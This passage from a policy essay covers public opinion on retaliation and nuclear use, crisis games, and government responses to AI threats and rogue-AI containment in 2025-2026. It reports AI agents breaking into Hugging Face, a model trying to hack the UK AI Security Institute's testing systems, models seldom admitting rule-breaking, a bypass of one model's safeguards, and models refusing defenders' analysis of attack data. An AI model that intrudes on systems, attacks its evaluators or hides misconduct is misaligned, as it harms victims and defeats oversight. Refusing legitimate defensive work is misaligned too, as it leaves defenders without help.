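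The US government held its first AI incident exercise in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry, including people from OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, took part in the four-hour exercise, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The exercise included the companies whose help the players in RAND's game had wanted, but the government did not disclose the scenario. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of AI simulations, far more than its reports on Robot Insurgency and the virus game cover. Outsiders therefore see only a small and perhaps atypical part of what officials have practised.

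### Retaliation for a cyberattack

Surveys can reach many more people than a game, and researchers can change one detail at a time. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used one to test whether Americans care how an enemy attacks or only how much harm the attack does. They published the full study in 2019. In an account for Good Authority, a political science site, they say they recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

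In a survey experiment described in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018), each respondent read one of nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The versions varied the means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the result (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout). When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents would retaliate with air strikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one.

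So people favoured weaker retaliation for a cyberattack, even with the same number of deaths, but the size of the difference is uncertain. If the nine groups were about equal, each had roughly 120 people, and the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points. The real gap could be anywhere from very small to 25 points. The direction of the difference is more certain, because Kreps and Schneider found that respondents were less willing to retaliate against cyberattacks in general when the consequences were comparable.

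They suggest several reasons. A cyberattack has no visible bombs, deaths from a failed water supply might come days later, and people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands. People also know that the culprit is harder to identify. Most of these reasons would also apply to an attack by an AI, at least until the AI began to control vehicles and robots that people could see.

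Doubt about who attacked may matter most. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin found that the certainty and timing of attribution affected support for retaliation more than the means of attack or its effects did. Another team asked 2,025 people to choose between pairs of scenarios, such as one in which intelligence pointed to China with 70% certainty and one in which it pointed to Britain with 40% certainty. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) reports that support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. These results agree with what RAND's players said and come from much larger samples.

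Leal and Musgrave (2023) varied several features of an attack at once and found that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but accept harsher measures as deaths and economic damage rise. They found no clear point at which people switch from one to the other, and write that there is "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks (quoted in The World's *Ladder theory part II*, 2022). This fits with the earlier experiment, since support can rise with the damage and still be lower for a cyberattack at each level of damage. However, retaliation in kind would mean little against a rogue AI.

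In some games, officials have been even more cautious than the public. Kreps and Schneider wrote that in crisis games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any size than to respond with military force. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a cyber crisis game in which players acting as Chinese leaders mostly preferred to wait, gather intelligence and use diplomacy. In a matching survey of 800 people, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% an offensive cyber operation.

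RAND's players, by contrast, said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war. The difference may be due to RAND's scenario, in which the attack was already killing people in an American city and might continue. It may also be easier to call something an act of war in a discussion than to choose to fight one. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reported that Schneider saw an emerging consensus that cyberattacks are not unusually escalatory. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* is more cautious. It points out that two nuclear-armed rivals have never used cyber operations against each other during a military crisis, and argues that existing research gives no grounds for confidence about what would happen. That caution seems right for the attack in RAND's first turn, which is more severe than any cyberattack on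 record.

### Public support for using nuclear weapons

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that the American public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, although many people think a taboo would stop leaders and voters from considering them whatever the advantages. Respondents read that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on it. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance was only 45%. Those who still objected mostly feared setting a precedent that could lead another country to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

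Later experiments used scenarios with many more deaths. In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city could spare the United States an invasion that would kill 20,000 of its soldiers. About 60% of respondents approved of the strike even when it would kill two million Iranian civilians.

Schwartz (2024) tested whether people object more when another country uses nuclear weapons than when their own does. American officials had assumed so since at least 1950, when NSC 68 warned that a nuclear war would have proportionately less support in western Europe than at home. In experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz randomly varied which country carried out the strike. He reported in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, and that support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the strike. A government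 might therefore meet less public opposition in friendly countries than it expected.

These results can be reconciled with Kreps and Schneider's conclusion that Americans would see a nuclear response to a cyberattack as excessive, if people judge nuclear weapons by their usefulness. In the Syrian and Iranian scenarios, the bomb achieved something respondents wanted that other weapons would achieve less reliably or with more American deaths. After a cyberattack, it would mainly punish the attacker.

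A president could appeal to the same reasoning by presenting a nuclear pulse as the only way to stop a rogue AI, and might win considerable support. That support would depend on people believing the pulse would work, which Vermeer's analysis gives them good reason to doubt. None of these experiments asked about a weapon exploded above the respondents' own country, and Americans who approved of a strike on Syria or Iran did not expect to lose their own electricity and water. The targets in Schwartz's scenarios also had no nuclear weapons, whereas a pulse over China or Russia could bring nuclear retaliation.

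### From hypothetical answers to real decisions

Survey respondents risk nothing by approving a nuclear strike. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that the best-known experiments used fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. They ran their own before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. In a real crisis, people would hear politicians, generals and scientists argue. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes later work by Sagan and Valentino in which Americans' attitudes changed depending on the arguments they encountered in press reports. The percentages from any one experiment therefore poorly predict what the public would say during an emergency.

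Comparisons between groups are more dependable than estimates of overall support. If two randomly chosen groups read the same story with one detail changed, the lack of real stakes affects both, so a difference in their answers probably comes from that detail. We can be fairly confident that doubt about the culprit lowers support for retaliation, but much less confident that 42% of Americans would support air strikes after a particular attack.

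Public opinion might also have little influence on the first decisions, because a president with an hour to decide whether to cut off a data centre would not wait for a poll. The public would have more influence over how long a shutdown could last, since people can put up with a day without networks more easily than a month. None of these surveys asked how long people would tolerate a shutdown.

Crisis games are better at finding gaps in a plan than at predicting the outcome of a real crisis. If officials ask for a list of machines to disconnect and nobody has one, the list is missing in reality too. But when those officials say they would cooperate with China, they are stating an intention that they haven't had to defend to Congress or back with an offer to China. A president might also reject their advice.

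Researchers could narrow some of these gaps fairly cheaply. In a survey, they could describe one attack on a water system and tell different groups that China, criminals, a rogue AI or an unknown attacker was responsible. They could then ask about network shutdowns and power cuts as well as air strikes. They could also run a game in which China and the AI companies have their own teams, to test whether the cooperation that every group in RAND's exercise wanted is achievable when the other players have different interests.

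## What governments have done about AI threats since 2025

The officials in RAND's games knew that the deaths were simulated. Since 2025 governments have also made real decisions about AI, which we can compare with what the theorists expected. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that frightened states would sabotage a rival's AI project and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. A state bombed data centres in March 2026, but for a different reason.

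### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. A nearby explosion damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

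AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two of the Emirates region's three zones. They damaged the buildings and cut the power, and in some places the fire suppression systems then soaked the equipment. Three large banks, several payment companies and the delivery app Careem reported disruptions. Amazon warned customers that repairs would take a long time.

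Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately attacked the Bahrain site to find out how such centres were "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). The American armed forces use AWS, and news organisations had reported that the forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any military work.

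It is doubtful that Iran was targeting a particular military system. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings. An American air force contractor said the government keeps its more sensitive work in facilities reserved for it in the United States. Iran's explanation was also about the Bahrain site, the only one that no drone hit directly. RUSI suggests that Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies or make ordinary people feel the war. These motives are more convincing because Iran could have acted on them without knowing what was on the servers.

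Iran attacked the data centres because they were part of its enemies' economy and war effort, not because it thought an AI system was dangerous. American aircraft bombed Iraqi power stations in 1991 for much the same reason. Even if Claude was running in one of the buildings, Iran would have objected that it worked for the Pentagon, not that nobody controlled it.

The strikes do show how easily a state could stop the machines in a data centre. Cooling units and generators usually stand outside, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the *Financial Times* that destroying some of the cooling could take a whole site offline. But Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, which cloud companies make easy. A rogue AI with a copy in another region could start again there.

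A government that wanted to bomb a data centre to stop a rogue AI would face a legal problem that RUSI describes. An attacker may lawfully strike a site used for both civilian and military work only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. Cloud companies don't publish lists of who uses which building, and work can move between buildings, so an attacker may have no idea what the military benefit would be. Finding out which building held a rogue AI could be just as hard.

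### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. This was the American government's most forceful public step against an AI system. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

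The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could let someone use the model as a cyberweapon. He said officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a narrow weakness that revealed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

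Politics may have influenced the decision. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since earlier in the year, the defence secretary celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. So we can't tell whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

Commerce did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export regulations, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Officials can require a licence immediately by sending a company a letter, and had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

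It is less clear what Anthropic was exporting. Its users send questions to its servers and never receive the model's weights, so a ban on exporting weights would affect only foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the problem. Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But Harvard Law Review points out that under the department's guidance, having potential access to such material does not count as an export. American export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that.

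The government soon retreated. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had enough safeguards "to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Four days later he lifted the remaining restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The government had issued the original order because it feared that attackers would use the models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also cut off people defending allied countries against cyberattacks.

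This episode is good evidence that the American government can get a powerful model withdrawn within about a day. Colgan and colleagues expected officials to need the courts if a company refused to stop a rogue system. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused an informal request. It then obeyed a formal order, even though the order's legal basis was debatable. A company that wants to keep its government's goodwill may comply without waiting for a court ruling.

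But the order worked because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled. If someone had stolen the weights, Commerce would have had nobody to send an order to. The order also restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to turn them off. American employees could in principle have kept using them inside the company, where a rogue AI would probably first cause trouble.

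### Government approval without a licensing law

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily with the government. The executive order explicitly did not authorise a licensing requirement for new models. But on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. The government approved a broad release in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

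The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that companies could hardly treat such requests as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge restrictions in court. The administration reportedly finished its framework for such models in August but did not publish it. Adam Conner wrote in the center's October article that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*).

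*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or held back several of them. If this is true, the American government has done more about dangerous AI than its public actions suggest. But VandeHei does not name the models or explain what was wrong with them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the government stopped anything dangerous.

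### The request to pause cryptography research

Banks, shops and messaging services keep data secret with cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. In 2026 AI models became much better at this kind of mathematics. On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking cryptography. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to go to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

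The two companies responded with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

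The statement did not mention a request to pause, and the companies did not announce a pause. They quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. VandeHei wrote the next day that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. On 8 December the agency said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). An official who had asked for a pause in one field could still believe that.

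The US government's main response was to get people to replace the vulnerable cryptography. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to switch to the new standards faster, and eight large technology companies supported it. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the mixed messages confused even security experts and that cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. By the weekend an American official was telling people they did not need to hoard food.

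This was a fairly easy case, since the companies reported the problem themselves and replacement methods already existed. Even so, private discussions began in the summer and the public warning didn't come until December. Some of the delay may have been sensible, because an earlier warning could have shown attackers where to look. In an AI emergency, officials might have only hours to decide what to tell the public, and people deciding whether to store water would need a clearer message than cryptocurrency investors got in December.

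### Official reactions when AI agents attacked real targets

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a week after the government cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release, and one of the two models involved was a version of GPT-5.6. But the agents were running in an internal test with their usual safeguards removed. A government that reviews models for release may learn little about what companies do with them beforehand.

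The response in Washington to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was mostly talk. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory safety tests and incident reporting, as well as international cooperation, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* (2026). Sam Altman went to Capitol Hill to meet senators. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) urged Congress to investigate. Former officials warned that old computer systems and contractors could give an AI similar ways into government networks (Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026)).

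Officials depended on OpenAI for much of what they knew. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* objected that the public and policymakers would learn only what the companies chose to disclose. It listed basic questions for Congress to ask, such as whether OpenAI noticed the breach before Hugging Face did, and whether it had rules about when to tell the police or the government.

In late September the leading AI companies and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation in response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but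 said it was only a start. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, also oversees the intelligence agencies.

In July an AI agent attacked a real target during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which investigated the incident itself. That month the institute also announced that a model had tried to hack its testing systems. It said the attempt had not damaged its infrastructure. It tightened its security and did not name the model's developer. The institute has called for independent monitoring of AI systems, partly because models seldom admitted to breaking the rules when its staff questioned them. It could publish its findings without having to persuade a company to share them, although it too chose what to leave out.

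The American government was stricter with Anthropic in June, over possible misuse of its models, than it publicly was with OpenAI in July, over what OpenAI's agents had already done. Officials may have seen nothing left to stop, since OpenAI had shut the test down. They may also have been stricter with Anthropic because they were already in a dispute with the company. A government that reacted mainly to public releases could miss a dangerous system that no customer had used.

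When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, American AI models refused to analyse the attack data because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Its staff used an openly available Chinese model instead. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to keep AI available for defence during a crisis. A government that suddenly restricted the best models would have to make sure that defenders could still use them or already had a substitute.

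### Emergency powers and plans in the United States

President Trump said of robots that people would "always have something to stop them", according to Axios. To stop dangerous machines, he would probably have to use legal powers that Congress created for other emergencies.

A section of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming that the country is at war or under threat of war. It is unclear whether an AI system that acted on its own would qualify. A president who wanted to shut down networks quickly might therefore be tempted to blame a foreign state without evidence that one was responsible. The energy secretary can give electricity companies emergency orders to protect the grid, but using that power to cut off a data centre and stop its software would stretch its purpose. Members of Congress have proposed an AI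 Kill Switch Act and a Frontier Act, which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to fill these gaps.

Government plans mainly cover ordinary cyberattacks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to the government's existing procedures for cyber incidents. This would help officials find the right people to call, but procedures for repairing hacked computers do not cover when to shut down a data centre that the government does not own.

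Loss of control has also begun to appear in legislation. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) links policymakers' growing interest in the subject to measures such as a new Californian law and a bill in the US Senate. The Californian law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable as a loss of control.

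### Powers and plans in Britain, the European Union and China

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. It also thought Britain relied too heavily on AI companies' voluntary promises, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The centre proposed letting ministers make companies share information and restrict public access to their models during an emergency, TIME reported. It published another report, on governing loss of control, in February 2026.

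The centre's warning needs some qualification, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens water or energy supplies or disrupts communications. These regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, probably including closing a data centre. But no government has used this power, and ministers may use it only if an emergency is happening or about to happen and existing laws might not be enough. It would be hard to use while officials were still arguing about whether a model was dangerous, and it would do little about a model running in California. The UK Government (2026) announced that it would review the act and asked for people's views.

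British ministers have been vague about how they are preparing for a loss of control over AI. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, would include it. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government kept the register under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A chronic risk is a long-term problem, but emergency planners need a particular event to rehearse. When asked how departments coordinated their preparations for loss of control, another minister pointed to the AI Security Institute's research (Parallel Parliament).

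A UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still going through the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science office. It would bring large data centres under the rules for critical services, but it would not require operators to be able to safely disable an AI system that an attacker had taken over.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power, from August 2026, to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market if it poses a serious risk. This is a clearer legal basis than the one Commerce used in June. However, the power applies only to companies that sell or supply a product, so it would not help against copies that nobody was supplying, and the Commission can't turn off servers in Texas. Member states also remain responsible for their own national security, so closing networks across Europe would need many governments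 to act together.

China's government has the broadest powers over networks. Its cabinet can restrict communications in a particular area during a major emergency, and after riots in 2009 the authorities cut most people in Xinjiang off from the wider internet for about ten months. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety among the risks but doesn't explain how officials would find a rogue system. China has also not promised to warn other countries if it loses control of an AI system.

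Companies have very different deadlines for telling the authorities that something has gone wrong.

| Place | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents at large AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| European Union | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving a leading model, under a voluntary code | 2 days |
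| Britain | Serious cyber incidents at important services, under the bill | 24 hours for a first notice |
| China | Serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure | 1 hour |

A short deadline is useful only if the company has noticed the incident. Even then, none of these rules would automatically get a warning to a rival government. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis, because leaders will not have time to negotiate from scratch during one. It also recommends that governments set up back channels and links between technical experts. This is sound advice, and much cheaper to follow than most of the preparations that writers on AI propose.

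### What a government can switch off at home

Governments have more practice shutting down networks than shutting down AI. Most have done it to control protests or elections, but Iran and Russia have recently also done it to stop attacks.

In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, hackers disrupted a large Iranian bank and robbed a cryptocurrency exchange. Iran then cut nearly all its connections to the global internet for several days. A government spokeswoman said the shutdown was a response to cyberattacks and to enemy drones controlled over the internet. The government had spent years building a domestic network so that some banks and public services could keep working without foreign connections. But many Iranians could no longer reach relatives abroad or read Israeli warnings about where the next bombs would fall.

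Since May 2025, Russian authorities have repeatedly turned off mobile internet in parts of the country, saying that Ukrainian drones use it to navigate. During the shutdowns, people could not pay by card or order taxis. In September, the government published a list of services that would stay available. Ukraine has kept attacking, and outsiders can't easily tell how many drones the shutdowns stopped.

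The Russian case is probably the closest precedent for a shutdown against an AI, because it was aimed at machines and the authorities had time to learn from it. They began with crude local shutdowns, then worked out a list of services people could not do without. A government facing a rogue AI would want such a list on the first day. But the AI might be able to use any service left online, and shutting down mobile phones would hardly affect a data centre connected by cable.

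The Taliban went further in Afghanistan on 29 September 2025, cutting off internet and mobile phone service across almost the whole country for about two days. Banks closed, airlines cancelled flights and aid agencies lost contact with many of their staff, a month after a deadly earthquake. Afghanistan has relatively few connections to the outside world, and the authorities can easily control them. A shutdown would take longer to carry out and do more damage in the United States, which has many private networks. Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost its economy at least 90 million dollars by one official estimate, when far fewer businesses depended on the internet.

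These cases make it quite believable that a frightened government would cut its own country off from the internet, even if doing so caused serious harm. They are much weaker evidence that this would contain an AI. An AI already inside the country could keep using the domestic network, and one abroad would be unaffected unless other governments also acted, which Vermeer doubts they could do in time. The governments in these cases also didn't have to search every computer for a hidden program before reconnecting. The Taliban, for example, restored service when they chose to.

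### Which history this resembles

The American government's actions since 2025 look most like its earlier attempts to control encryption, which failed because determined users obtained it anyway. In 2026 the government again used export rules against software, and the NSA reportedly asked researchers to hold back. But the government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 took effect quickly because the company held the only authorised copies of its models. Once rivals or open developers can match a restricted model, an order to one company will achieve much less.

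The White House accord resembles the Asilomar conference, because in both cases the government left the people developing the technology to police themselves. But the companies that signed the accord are competing for enormous profits, and few of the biologists at Asilomar were.

No government is publicly known to have bombed a data centre or threatened a nuclear electromagnetic pulse to stop the development of a dangerous AI. This agrees with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that most states worried about a weapons programme never attack it, and with the restraint of nuclear-armed rivals during the Cold War. It is weak evidence against the forecasts of Hendrycks and colleagues, because they expected attacks when a country was close to dominating the others, and governments may not think anyone has reached that point.

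No government has yet faced the extreme case of an AI system that is spreading on its own, killing people and ignoring its developer's attempts to stop it. In 2026, officials could write to a company, and the company could still turn off its machines. Their mild reactions are a reasonable guide to how they would treat another contained incident, but a poor guide to what they would do if water supplies failed. At the beginning of 2020, few people expected democratic governments to order most of their citizens to stay at home, but many had done so by April.
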